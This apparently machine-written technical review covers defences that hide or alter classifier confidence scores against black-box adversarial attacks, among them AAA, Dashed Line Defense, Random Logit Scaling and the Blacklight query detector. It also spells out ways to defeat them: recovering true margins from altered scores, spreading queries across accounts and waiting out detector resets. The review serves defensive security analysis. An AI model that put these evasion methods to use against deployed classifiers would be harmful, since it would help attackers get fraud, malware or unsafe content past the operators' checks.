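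A category can be more misleading when it is the most likely label instead of a range of risk. In BI-RADS, a standard system for reporting breast images, category 3 means "probably benign", with a cancer risk of at most 2%. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) describes a program that gives a lesion a 70% chance of belonging in category 3 and a 30% chance of belonging in the more suspicious category 4A. If the cancer risks in these categories are 1% and 6%, the risk for this lesion is

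$$0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.06 = 0.025$$

The program would report category 3, although the lesion's 2.5% risk is above that category's 2% limit. With these figures, the risk stays above the limit until the chance of category 3 reaches 80%. The margin is narrow, and *Accuracy Is Not Risk* acknowledges that modest errors in the assumed risks could erase it. But if the program also reported the estimated risk, the doctor could at least see that it was above the limit.

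### What readers understand by "likely"

Services that name their bands with words depend on users understanding those words the same way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has long faced this problem because its reports use terms such as "likely" and "very unlikely" with defined probability ranges. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked people to read sentences from an IPCC report and give their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each term was meant to express.

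Readers varied so much that their ranges for different terms overlapped, and some put the terms in the wrong order. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which reviews this research, adds that readers tend to move towards the middle of the scale, underestimating high probabilities and overestimating low ones. The IPCC defines "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10%. A user with a decision threshold of 10% who takes the term to mean 20% would act on cases they should leave alone.

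Giving readers a table of definitions helped only slightly. Budescu and colleagues got better agreement by printing the range next to the term each time, as in "very likely" followed by "90% chance or greater". Budescu (2016) recommended that the IPCC always do this, stop using overlapping categories, and set category boundaries where the public would expect them.

Official definitions of words like "likely" also differ, so a user who has learned one may misread another. The table gives the range for "likely" in four schemes. Three are collected in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, and the fourth, from US intelligence, appears in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*.

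| Scheme | Range for "likely" |
|---|---|
| IPCC | 66–100% |
| European Food Safety Authority | 66–90% |
| NATO | 60–90% |
| US intelligence | 55–80% |

An event is "likely" under all four schemes only if its probability is between 66% and 80%. At 57%, it is "likely" only under the US intelligence scheme, and at 95%, only under the IPCC's.

### Services that return words or colours

Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, has a feature called SafeSearch that checks images for adult, spoof, medical, violent and racy content. It rates each category on a five-level scale from "VERY_UNLIKELY" to "VERY_LIKELY", with a separate value for unknown. In the sample response in Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)*, an image is "UNLIKELY" to be adult, "POSSIBLE" to be racy and "LIKELY" to be violent.

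Google Cloud describes the scale as a "bucketized representation of likelihood" that is "intended to give clients highly stable results across model upgrades", so its stated purpose is stability, not security. If an upgrade changes an image's score from 0.83 to 0.86 but both scores fall in the same bucket, the customer's software treats the image the same way. One of the service's software references still lists an older numerical field for confidence in the adult rating, but Google Cloud marks it as obsolete.

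The definitions of the levels mostly repeat their names. "VERY_LIKELY", for example, means that the image is very likely to belong to the category. The definitions don't give probability ranges, so a customer can't use them to tell whether "POSSIBLE" is above or below a decision threshold of 0.1.

The breast-ultrasound program gives its users much more information, since each category has a numerical range and corresponds to a clinical action. A third example is VideaAI, a dental platform that shows the risk of disease in three colours instead of as a probability. Dreyfuss and Hoong mention it to show how common coarsening already is, and they argue that developers often choose the cutoffs between categories by intuition. Their experiment suggests that this can worsen performance, because the groups with thresholds of 30% and 70% did worse than the group with 50%.

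### Making a band usable

A user who sees only a band needs to know how often cases in that band turn out to be positive to choose between two actions, but not which scores the band covers. Suppose a website loses nine times as much by showing an explicit image as by hiding a harmless one, so its decision threshold is a 10% probability that an image is explicit. If 20% of the images that the service rates "POSSIBLE" are explicit, the website should hide every image with that rating.

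Customers can measure this rate themselves if the service doesn't publish it. If a customer checks 100 images rated "POSSIBLE" and finds 20 explicit ones, the estimate is 20% with a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is precise enough for this decision. A rate measured on the customer's own images may also be more useful than a published average, because explicit images may be more common on some websites than others. The customer would have to measure it again after a model upgrade, because the error rate can change even if the labels stay the same.

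Publishing the edges of each band helps users judge how much the band hides. A user with a threshold of 0.1 who learns that "POSSIBLE" covers probabilities from 0.05 to 0.5 can ask for another edge or send the whole band to a reviewer. Publishing the edges also gives an attacker the approximate score of any image found at an edge, but the attacker can find and follow an edge without knowing its value. Publishing the measured rate for a whole band gives the attacker less information, because it doesn't reveal any particular image's score.

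If the bands are divided at the scores where the user's action changes, the user can decide as well as with the exact score, and an attacker who can observe the action learns little more from the band. Someone who tests a payment system already finds out whether the bank approves, reviews or refuses each payment, so three bands that match those actions would add almost nothing. But if the bank reviews payments without telling the customer, reporting the middle band would reveal a dividing point that would otherwise stay hidden.

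## Returning altered scores instead of hiding them

A service can also return a full list of scores but alter them to mislead attackers. An attacker running a random search needs to know whether a small change to the input raised or lowered the margin, while most users only need a rough idea of how confident the classifier is. Several research teams have tried to exploit this difference by returning scores that stay roughly right but move in the wrong direction when the input changes slightly.

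### Reversing the trend inside each interval

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2022, alters the logits after the classifier has chosen its label. It divides the possible logit margins into intervals of width $\tau$ and finds the middle of the interval that contains the true margin $m$:

$$a = \left( \left\lfloor \frac{m}{\tau} \right\rfloor + \frac{1}{2} \right) \tau$$

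The linear version, AAA-linear, then aims for a margin $m'$ on the opposite side of that middle:

$$m' = a - \alpha (m - a)$$

The default settings are $\tau = 6$ and $\alpha = 1$. The first interval runs from 0 to 6, with its midpoint at 3, so $m' = 6 - m$. The stop sign's logit margin of 1.1 becomes 4.9. An attacker discards a change that lowers the true margin to 0.8, because the service reports 5.2, and keeps one that raises it to 1.5, because the service reports 4.5.

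An attacker who follows the reported margins makes the image look more and more like a stop sign to the classifier. They stop making progress when the true margin is almost 6 and the reported margin is almost 0, because the next interval begins just above 6 and the reported margin jumps to nearly 12. The label stays the same throughout, because the target margin is positive whenever the true margin is.

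AAA also tries to give users a calibrated confidence score. It starts from the confidence $p_{cal}$ that temperature scaling would produce and searches for logits $z$ that minimise

$$| m(z) - m' | + \beta \, | p_{top}(z) - p_{cal} |$$

where $p_{top}$ is the highest probability and $\beta$ is 5 by default. The search takes 100 steps, but it involves only the logits, so it is fast. On CIFAR-10 it raised the time per image from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds.

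The table gives results for a CIFAR-10 network under Square Attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Random Noise Defense adds a little random noise to each input before the network classifies it.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | ECE | Accuracy after 100 queries | After 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78% | 3.52% | 39.38% | 0.09% |
| Adversarial training | 87.02% | 11.00% | 78.30% | 67.44% |
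| Random Noise Defense | 91.05% | 6.32% | 60.83% | 49.15% |
| AAA-linear | 94.84% | 2.46% | 81.36% | 80.59% |

With AAA, the last 2,400 queries lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so nearly all the successful attacks came early, before the attacker needed the scores much. QueryNet, an attack that also uses substitute models, was more effective and cut accuracy to 49.63%.

The comparison with adversarial training favours AAA, but adversarial training makes the network itself harder to fool, which also helps against attackers who don't use scores. AAA doesn't remove any adversarial examples and protects only against attackers who rely on the reported margins.

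### Alternating between lowering and raising the margin

An attacker who knows about AAA-linear can do the opposite of what the scores suggest. Chen and colleagues tried this with 100 queries per image, and accuracy fell from 81.36% to 57.31%. They therefore proposed a second version, AAA-sine, which replaces the straight lines with a wave:

$$m' = m - \alpha \tau \sin\left( \pi \left( 1 - \frac{2(m - a)}{\tau} \right) \right)$$

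Here $\alpha$ is 0.7. The table shows the target margins in the first interval as an attack makes progress.

| True margin | AAA-linear | AAA-sine |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.6 |

With AAA-sine, the reported margin falls, rises and falls again, so an attacker who always moves in one direction gets stuck. In the same 100-query test, accuracy was 78.34% against the ordinary attack and 76.41% against the reversed one. But 100 queries give an attacker little chance to recover after moving in the wrong direction, and neither attacker changed direction partway through.

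Two teams later tested attackers who adapt to AAA. Fu and colleagues' attacker used Square Attack normally until 23 proposals in a row had brought no improvement. It then searched for higher reported margins until that stopped working too, and switched back. On the ImageNet network RegNet-Y, with a perturbation limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries, accuracy with AAA-sine fell from 61.7% to 41.5%. Accuracy with AAA-linear fell further, from 79.9% to 17.5%.

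Dashtbani and colleagues call their version the Pendulum attack. Against AAA-sine on CIFAR-10, with a period of 4 and up to 10,000 queries, plain Square Attack succeeded on 45.80% of images. Switching direction after ten failures raised that to 81.42%. The successful attacks needed an average of 2,946 queries, compared with 115 for the plain attack's smaller set of successes. One likely reason for the higher count is that the reported margin rises on both sides of a low point, so an attacker who starts climbing may go back towards the original image and have to try again.

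AAA-sine therefore still slows attacks. The Pendulum attack might achieve little against a service that blocks an account after a few hundred queries. But the claim that AAA-sine withstands adaptive attacks was based on a test that was too short.

### A dashed line in place of a wave

Fu and colleagues argue that any smooth curve has stretches where the reported margin moves steadily, and that an attacker who alternates can use each of them. Their own Dashed Line Defense breaks the curve into short pieces that alternate between two lines. If an interval of width $\tau$ starts at $b$, and the true margin is $r$ above $b$, the service reports one of two values:

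$$m_{high} = b + h\tau + (1 - h)\, r \qquad m_{low} = b + h\tau - h\, r$$

In their tests, $\tau$ was 6 and $h$ was 0.3, so in the first interval the upper line is $1.8 + 0.7m$ and the lower line is $1.8 - 0.3m$. The service switches between them each time the true margin changes by 0.12. The attacker below makes steady progress.

| True margin | Line | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3.06 | Lower | 0.88 |
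| 2.94 | Upper | 3.86 |
| 2.82 | Lower | 0.95 |
| 2.70 | Upper | 3.69 |

Progress lowers the reported margin on the upper line and raises it on the lower line. On the lower line, an attacker who holds the first image will reject all the later ones, since every better image in the interval has a higher reported margin. An attacker who looks for higher margins instead gets stuck in a similar way on the upper line. To escape, the attacker needs one change big enough to reach the next interval or to change the label.

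Fu and colleagues prove that a version which picks the line at random is very hard to beat with ordinary random search. If no single step can change the margin by more than $\epsilon$, and the service chooses the upper line with probability $p$, the attack succeeds with a probability of at most

$$p^{\lfloor (\tau - \epsilon)/\epsilon \rfloor}$$

even with unlimited queries. With $p = 0.5$ and steps of at most 0.5, that is 1 in 2,048. With steps of up to 3, it is 1 in 2, so the guarantee is worth little against attackers who make large changes. The theorem also assumes that the image starts with a margin of at least 6. In the experiments, Square Attack fooled a WideResNet-50 on about 30% of images despite this version of the defence.

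They recommend the fixed version because an attacker can defeat the random one by repeating each query until both values appear, then using the higher value, which always falls as the attack progresses. They say this takes five queries on average when $p$ is 0.5, but the correct average is three, because the second value takes two more queries on average to appear after the first.

The next table gives the WideResNet-50's accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly before the attack. The attacker in the last column uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a change that makes the reported margin worse, but less often as the attack goes on.

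| Defence | Ordinary Square Attack | Alternating direction | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 5.9% | 58.1% |
| AAA-sine | 52.4% | 36.8% | 55.9% |
| AAA-linear | 73.4% | 22.2% | 61.9% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 71.9% | 60.9% |

Fu and colleagues treat 60.9% as the worst case for their defence. However, simulated annealing leaves 58.1% accuracy even with no defence, so it is a weak attack. With their settings, the attacker initially accepts a change that raises the margin by 1 about 96% of the time, which is close to moving at random. An attack this weak on unaltered scores can't show how well the defence would hold up against a stronger one.

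A stronger attack follows from the two formulas. In the first interval, the lower line produces values up to 1.8 and the upper line produces values from 1.8 to 6, so an attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can tell which line the service used and solve for the true margin. A report of 0.88 must come from the lower line, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.88)/0.3, or about 3.06. In later intervals, the attacker first subtracts the right multiple of 6. The attacker can thus recover the exact margin from each answer, and ordinary Square Attack works as it would without the defence.

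None of the four tactics Fu and colleagues tested includes this calculation, so their results apply to attackers who don't know the two constants. An attacker might be able to estimate the constants by blending two photographs in small steps and plotting the reported margins, which should fall along two sets of straight lines.

### Random noise and random scaling

Other defences return different scores each time the same image is submitted. Random Noise Defense (2021) adds random noise to the input, while Boundary Defense (Aithal and Li, 2022) adds it to the logits. An attacker comparing two similar images then can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the images or the noise.

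Both can change the label. Suppose the service adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of the stop sign's logits. The difference between the noise on "stop" and the noise on "yield" then has a standard deviation of 1.41. In about 22% of queries, the noise favours "yield" by more than the margin of 1.1, and the service returns the wrong label for an ordinary photograph. With a margin of 5.9, this would happen about once in 65,000 queries, so the errors fall mainly on images the classifier was already unsure about.

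Average accuracy drops much less, because most test images have large margins. Dashtbani and colleagues measured losses of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points for Boundary Defense on three CIFAR-10 networks and 2.2 points on an ImageNet network. For Random Noise Defense, the losses on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.1 to 1.1 points with weak noise and from 0.5 to 4.0 points with noise twice as strong.

Dashtbani and colleagues avoid this drawback with Random Logit Scaling, which multiplies all the logits by the same random positive number. The classes stay in the same order, so the label can't change. They draw the number uniformly from 0.5 to 10, or in another version from 0.5 to 1,000. The stop sign's confidence is 0.548 if the number is 0.5 and 0.996 if it is 5.

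An attacker can respond to all three defences by repeating each query and averaging the answers. The table shows how often Square Attack succeeded on a CIFAR-10 network within 1,000 steps. The attacker with ten answers per step was allowed ten times as many queries.

| Defence | One answer per step | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random Noise Defense (weak noise) | 56.76% | 82.70% |
| Boundary Defense | 56.51% | 69.91% |
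| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.48% | 55.48% |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.34% | 42.53% |

The wider range seems to offer good protection, but mostly by removing information from the scores. For the stop sign, any multiplier above about 4.2 pushes the confidence over 0.99. With a range of 0.5 to 1,000, this happens in more than 99% of answers, so the service returns little more than the label.

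The calibration results support the same conclusion. The wider range raised the network's ECE from 2.68% without the defence to 4.48%. A service that claimed 100% confidence every time would have an ECE of 4.47%, because the network's accuracy was 95.53%.

Averaging may also be unnecessary. Multiplying the logits by one number changes all the gaps between them by the same factor, so the ratio of two gaps stays the same. The stop sign's lead over "yield" is 1.1 and its lead over "speed limit" is 2.8, a ratio of 0.393 whatever the multiplier. After the slight image alteration used earlier, the leads are 1.08 and 2.79, and the ratio falls to 0.387. The ratio reaches zero when the label is about to change, so an attacker can track progress towards that point with one query per image.

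This needs at least three classes and scores precise enough to reveal both gaps. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker receives the scaled logits, which would be precise enough. An attack that lowers the ratio differs slightly from one that lowers the margin, because it can also make short-term progress by widening the second gap. Only a test could show how much this difference matters.

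### Choosing the wrong direction on purpose

Gradient Confusion, which Javeri and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses the true gradient, which the attacker doesn't have. For each query, the service calculates how every logit changes with every pixel value. It then works out the direction in which to steer the attacker, ideally opposite to the one that lowers the true margin.

Next, the service searches for a list of probabilities that would suggest this direction while changing the scores by no more than 0.5 in total. If another class then has the highest score, the service adjusts the two scores to restore the original label. The same input always gets the same answer, so an attacker learns nothing by repeating a query. The extra calculation adds about 15% to the time per query.

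On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries and a perturbation limit of 0.05, Square Attack succeeded on 99.38% of images without a defence, 47.31% with Random Logit Scaling, 43.41% with AAA-sine and 30.71% with Gradient Confusion. On an ImageNet vision transformer, the attack succeeded less often against AAA-sine (26.74%) than against Gradient Confusion (33.83%).

In practice the defence pushes attackers off course but doesn't reverse their direction. Javeri and colleagues measured the angle between the true gradient and the one implied by the altered scores. On ten ImageNet photographs it lay between about 25 and 84 degrees, often near 50. Following a direction 50 degrees off still lowers the true margin, at about 64% of the best possible rate. At that angle, an attacker trying small random changes would misjudge whether the margin had risen or fallen about 28% of the time (50 divided by 180), which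 slows the search but leaves most of its decisions correct.

The angle also can't fully explain why these defences work. AAA more than halved the success rate of Square Attack on both ImageNet networks, even though AAA's angles on the same kind of test were close to zero, which should have left attackers almost unhindered.

The adaptive tests of Gradient Confusion were limited because they used attacks that were not designed for it. One attack averaged ten answers, which wastes queries because the answers are identical. The other, the Pendulum attack, was built for AAA's waves. On the vision transformer, averaging succeeded 24.04% of the time and the Pendulum attack 30.12%. Javeri and colleagues report the 30.12% as the worst case, but their ordinary Square Attack reached 33.83%.

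AAA and Random Noise Defense have had the most outside testing, since all three of the 2026 papers include them. Random Logit Scaling has had less. Javeri and colleagues tested it, but one of those colleagues, AmirMahdi Sadeghzadeh, helped invent it. The results here for Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion come from the teams that designed them. AAA's record is a reason to expect weaker results for both defences once outsiders try to break them.

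### Attackers who ignore the scores

A defence that preserves every label can't stop an attacker who reads only labels. Fu and colleagues say their defence neither helps nor harms against such attacks, and Dashtbani and colleagues say such attacks defeat theirs. Altered scores can therefore protect a classifier no better than returning the label alone.

Chen and colleagues accepted this limitation because they considered label-only attacks too slow to be a threat, but their appendix contains a counterexample. They ran a label-only attack called RamBo on the undefended CIFAR-10 network for 2,500 queries, this time limiting the overall size of the change. Accuracy was still 94.10% with a limit of 1.5, and they concluded that the attack had hardly any effect, but accuracy fell to 10.38% with a limit of 2.5.

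At that larger limit, the network with AAA kept 63.46% accuracy under Square Attack. But AAA returns practically the same labels as the undefended network, so RamBo should reduce the defended network's accuracy to about 10% as well. An attacker would therefore do much better by ignoring the altered scores than by using them.

Newer label-only attacks widen the gap. Dashed Line Defense kept 60.9% accuracy on a WideResNet-50 in its supposed worst case, with a limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the label-only attack DPAttack fooled a ResNet-50 on 97.5% of photographs with the same limit and only 1,000 queries. The networks differ, but nothing in Dashed Line Defense would make this attack harder. Altered scores are more useful against targeted attacks, where an attacker who reads only labels still needs thousands of queries.

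To hinder label-only attackers, a service has to change some of the labels it returns. PredCoin, a defence from 2021, is designed to recognise the queries an attacker uses to estimate a direction at the label boundary, and it makes the labels returned for those queries uncertain. *Closing the Gap*, a 2023 paper, proposes applying defences such as random input noise only when the classifier's confidence is low. Confidence is low near the label boundary, where attackers have to search but few ordinary inputs fall.

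Adding noise only to low-confidence inputs can avoid much of the accuracy loss caused by adding it to every input. Suppose that noise makes the classifier wrong on an extra 10% of low-confidence inputs and 1% of the others, and that 5% of ordinary inputs have low confidence. Adding noise to everything lowers accuracy by 1.45 percentage points, while adding it only to low-confidence inputs lowers it by 0.5. Customers with low-confidence inputs still get the extra 10% of wrong answers. An attacker can also repeat a query and take the most common label, unless the service gives the same altered answer every time.

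### What altered scores do to users

Chen and colleagues present AAA as good for users because accuracy stays the same and the ECE falls, but both measures are averages and can hide large errors in a few scores. Suppose that 970 of 1,000 predictions are perfectly calibrated and that the service reports 0.99 for the other 30, which are right only 73% of the time. The ECE is then an excellent 0.78%, although the service has badly misled 30 users. The paper also plots the scores in groups of 100 images to show how little AAA changes them, but within a group a score that is too high can cancel one that is too low.

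The altered scores can be badly wrong for individual inputs. Suppose a two-class fraud classifier considers two payments legitimate, the first with a logit margin of 5 (a 0.7% probability of fraud) and the second with a margin of 1 (a 26.9% probability). AAA-linear's target margins are 1 for the first and 5 for the second, which would swap their reported fraud probabilities.

The calibration term in AAA's formula is meant to keep the scores accurate, but its default weight is too low. Ignoring the temperature adjustment, moving either payment's margin all the way to its target adds 1.31 to the formula, while leaving it alone adds 4. The service prefers the smaller value, so it swaps the two payments' scores. A user whose decision threshold is 0.1 then blocks the safe payment and lets the risky one through.

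The table applies three of the defences to this classifier, using the settings from the papers.

| Defence | True probability of fraud | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|
| AAA-linear | 0.7% | 26.9% |
| AAA-linear | 26.9% | 0.7% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 4.5% | 29.3% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 26.9% | Anything from 0.005% to 37.8% |

Dashed Line Defense puts two payments with nearly the same risk on opposite sides of the threshold. With Random Logit Scaling, the result for a single payment depends on the random draw, and 82% of draws put the risky payment below 10%. The label is "legitimate" every time, so an accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

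These papers tested image classifiers with 10 or 1,000 classes. With that many, AAA can meet both of its targets by keeping the top score and changing the rest, which can cause a different kind of damage. If a 1,000-class network had scored the stop sign, the service could still report 0.7175 for "stop" but cut "yield" from 0.2388 to 0.0053 and spread the difference over the other classes. A driver-assistance program that slows down whenever "yield" is above 0.1 would then fail to slow down. The ECE doesn't reflect this change because the only score it uses is the top one.

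Javeri and colleagues measured how much five defences changed the scores of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they added up the sizes of the changes across all classes, so the largest possible total is 2. Half of the total is the probability that moved between classes. The accuracy losses are for ResNet-50.

| Defence | Accuracy lost | Average total change | Largest total change |
|---|---|---|---|
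| Random Noise Defense | 0.2 points | 0.11 | 1.03 |
| Boundary Defense | 1.7 points | 0.26 | 1.77 |
| AAA-sine | 0.3 points | 0.28 | 1.60 |
| Random Logit Scaling | 0 | 0.33 | 1.74 |
| Gradient Confusion | 0 | 0.58 | 1.25 |

Gradient Confusion moved 0.29 of the probability on average, enough to turn a score of 0.90 into 0.61. Its average total change exceeds the intended limit of 0.5, probably because the service rescales the scores after applying the limit. On CIFAR-10, however, Dashtbani and colleagues found that Random Logit Scaling with the narrower range changed the scores less on average than the noise defences did. Their network was probably already very confident about most images, so multiplying its logits barely changed the scores.

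An operator can reduce the damage by choosing smaller intervals, but Fu and colleagues found that this weakens the protection, especially when attackers may make larger changes. The usual width of 6 is very coarse for a user. In a two-class classifier, the first interval covers every confidence from 50% to 99.75%, where most decision thresholds lie.

A defence that alters scores but preserves the label doesn't harm users whose threshold matches the label's cutoff, but returning only the label would serve them equally well. Altered scores can mislead users who need more than the label. The service can't easily help them correct the scores, because attackers could also use any published method for recovering the true ones.

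Confidence bands also hide small changes in the score, but a higher band always means a higher score. AAA can give safe and risky payments the same score, so a customer who measured how often cases with that score turn out to be positive would be mixing the two. Altered scores have more published evidence than bands of slowing attackers who rely on scores. An operator who uses them should at least tell customers that the scores are unsuitable for ranking cases or setting thresholds.

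## Limiting who sees the score and how often they can ask

An operator that can tell its decision-makers from everyone else can send exact scores to the decision-makers and only a label, or nothing, to others. How much this protects the classifier depends on who can become a decision-maker and whether they would gain from the classifier's errors.

### Separate outputs for separate readers

An operator can restrict scores to its own software and staff, so that outsiders see at most the resulting action. A fraudster still learns as much from a refused payment as from a label. But each query requires another payment attempt on a working card, so a search that needs thousands of queries is impractical. A hospital's internal tool is better protected, because a patient can't submit a thousand versions of the same scan.

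Limiting who sees the scores works when those people want the classifier to be right, as a bank's fraud team does because trusting a wrong score costs the bank money. It fails when someone with access gains from an error. A clinic that earns more from positive findings could use a diagnostic program's scores to adjust its scans until the program reports a disease. A malware author can buy the same antivirus product as any other customer and test new files against it.

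Restricting scores to a trusted group also fails when anyone can join the group, as with a prediction service that asks new customers only for an email address. The operator could show new customers only labels until it has checked their identity, but some honest customers would then have to wait for scores they need.

### Scores in email headers

Scores can also reach outsiders by accident. Proofpoint's email filter scores incoming messages. According to the vulnerability record CVE-2019-20634, outsiders could collect these scores from email headers, the technical lines sent with each message, and use them to copy the filter's classifier. They could then use the copy to learn how to write emails that the real filter would score more favourably.

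Vassilev and colleagues describe the case as a demonstration by researchers that did not lead to real attacks. Email recipients rarely need the score, so an operator can remove it before delivery and log it for administrators. This slows down copying the classifier but doesn't prevent it, since an attacker can still train a copy using records of which messages arrive. Security companies have also sought patents on obscuring the output of malware classifiers, which shows that they recognised the problem but isn't evidence that the methods work.

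### What the security guidance recommends

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them, lists "Passive AI Output Obfuscation" as a mitigation. The entry recommends giving users less detailed output so that attackers learn less about the model and find it harder to optimise their inputs.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes software security advice, describes a control called "Obscure confidence" in *Input threats*. It advises operators to show confidence only as precisely as the task needs, which may mean rounding it, giving a range or removing it. OWASP also advises them to decide whether they need the control by assessing the risk of evasion, copying, inversion and membership inference, and to check that it doesn't make the system unacceptably worse at its job.

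The control has an exception for cases where users need confidence information, such as medical decision support. Even then, OWASP recommends minimizing the information, for example by rounding it or adding noise. That advice is too broad for a tool that only a hospital's own doctors can query, because coarser scores would add little security and noise could move a patient's score across a treatment threshold.

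OWASP acknowledges that attackers can still estimate confidence by making small changes to an input and watching the label, and that label-only membership inference still works. OWASP compares the control to gradient masking, a defence it calls fragile when used alone, and says operators should test how much the control reduces risk instead of assuming that it does.

In a separate control on model access, OWASP recommends identifying users and giving each role only the access it needs. An operator could extend this control to decide who sees scores. The remaining risks include insiders who misuse their access and outsiders who steal an authorised user's password.

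Vassilev and colleagues name three kinds of defence against adversarial examples that have held up under testing, and none of them hides the output. The first is adversarial training. The second, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label, which can guarantee that small changes to the input won't alter the label. The third, formal verification, uses software to prove the same kind of guarantee, but it doesn't scale well to large networks. All three reduce accuracy or need more computing time.

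Vassilev and colleagues mention limiting queries and detecting suspicious ones as defences against model copying, but warn that "motivated and well-resourced attackers" can get around both. The guidance as a whole therefore supports hiding scores as one of several protections.

### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many queries a user can make in a given time. OWASP gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 queries. At one query per minute, that attack would take about seven days, which gives the operator time to notice it. At the same rate, an untargeted label-only attack that needs 36 queries, the median for the best recent method on one ImageNet network, would take 36 minutes.

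Attackers can also divide the work among accounts. With a limit of 100 queries per account per day, one account would need 100 days to make 10,000 queries, but 100 accounts could make them in one day. OWASP suggests making accounts harder to create, for instance by verifying identities, and capping total use. However, an attacker who uses up the total allowance also shuts out paying customers.

Some services can't slow their users down. OWASP's examples are emergency dispatch, security software that must check all network traffic, and real-time fraud detection. A bank has to score every payment immediately, although it can still block a card after several refusals.

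### How Blacklight recognises related queries

An operator can look for signs of an attack in the queries instead of counting them. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of past queries and looking for sequences that seem to be building an adversarial example. Most attacks involve submitting many versions of one image, while ordinary customers mostly send unrelated images.

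Comparing whole images is slow. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet photograph with a million earlier ones. Their detector, Blacklight, compares short fingerprints instead and can check a query against 100,000 of them in a few milliseconds. It makes each fingerprint in four steps:

1. It rounds the pixel values in steps of 50 on the 0 to 255 scale, which removes most small changes.
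2. It writes the values in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for ImageNet).
3. It converts each run into a number with a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. A secret value mixed into the calculation stops outsiders from predicting the result.
4. It keeps the 50 highest numbers as the fingerprint.

If more than 25 of the 50 numbers match those of any earlier query, Blacklight flags the new query and the service refuses to answer it. Blacklight compares queries across all accounts, so switching accounts doesn't help the attacker.

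A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so it has 3,053 runs of 20. Changing one value affects at most 20 runs, so the fingerprint loses on average at most about 0.33 numbers out of 50 (50 × 20 / 3,053). The fingerprints of two versions of the same photograph will usually match, and those of unrelated photographs should have almost no numbers in common.

Li and colleagues tested five attacks on four image classifiers. The table gives the ImageNet results. ECO is a score-based attack that doesn't estimate gradients.

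| Attack | What the attacker sees | Queries before first detection | Share of the attack's queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 3 | 97.6% |
| ECO | Scores | 2 | 99.9% |
| NES, label-only version | Label | 6 | 95.2% |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 7 | 98.3% |
| Boundary Attack | Label | 48 | 94.9% |

Blacklight detected every attack on all four classifiers. When the service refused the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The 2019 detector flagged less than 2% of an attack's queries on CIFAR-10 because it cleared its history after each detection and relied on banning the account. Attackers who continued with new accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

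Blacklight also has to clear its history, perhaps once a day, to save storage. An attacker could stop at each refusal and continue after the next reset. Li and colleagues estimated that the fastest of their five attacks would then take about three years. That attack made roughly one query per day, so an attack needing 36 queries would take about five weeks at the same pace.

Short attacks are harder to detect in general. Li and colleagues simulated faster attacks by keeping only 10 evenly spaced queries from each recorded attack. Blacklight still detected all the ECO attacks and 95% of the score-based NES attacks, but only 48% of the Boundary attacks and 31% of the label-only NES attacks. The detector can't recognise the first query of any attack, because there is no earlier query from that attack to compare it with.

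### Harmless queries that look alike

At its default setting, Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of the harmless test images. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reported a false-positive rate of 0.2% on about a million small photographs. A larger history gives each new image more chances to match an old one, which may explain the difference.

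How much a false alarm harms customers depends on the operator's response. If the service wrongly refuses one image in a thousand, most customers will barely notice. If it bans the account instead, a customer who sends 1,000 images a day has a 37% chance of avoiding a ban on the first day ($0.999^{1000}$), assuming that false alarms are independent.

Some customers send similar images all the time. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, mixed attack queries with ordinary photographs and stills from fixed cameras. In the ImageNet tests, an average of 42% of the queries that Blacklight flagged were harmless, and most of these false alarms came from the camera stills. Adjusting Blacklight's settings to avoid false alarms reduced the share of attack queries it caught from 91% to 54%. An operator should therefore measure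 false alarms on its own customers' queries, since a rate measured on unrelated photographs could be far too low.

### Why hidden scores can help a detector

Hiding scores can make an attack longer, and a longer attack gives a detector more chances to notice it. If the detector catches each query independently with probability $p$, the chance that an attack of $n$ queries escapes completely is

$$E = (1 - p)^n$$

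With $p = 0.1\%$, a 100-query attack escapes detection about 90% of the time, and a 5,000-query attack about 0.7% of the time. Multiplying the number of queries by 50 raises the chance of escape to the 50th power, so even a weak detector becomes useful against long attacks. The benefit disappears if hiding the scores barely lengthens the attack, since a 36-query attack would escape about 96% of the time.

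Real detections are not independent, because an attacker who finds a way to get one query past the detector can often use it for all the others. Suppose that half of all attackers know such a method and that the detector catches each query from the other half with probability 0.2%. The average is still 0.1% per query, but about 50% of the 5,000-query attacks escape, instead of the 0.7% that would escape if detections were independent.

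### Attackers who adapt to the detector

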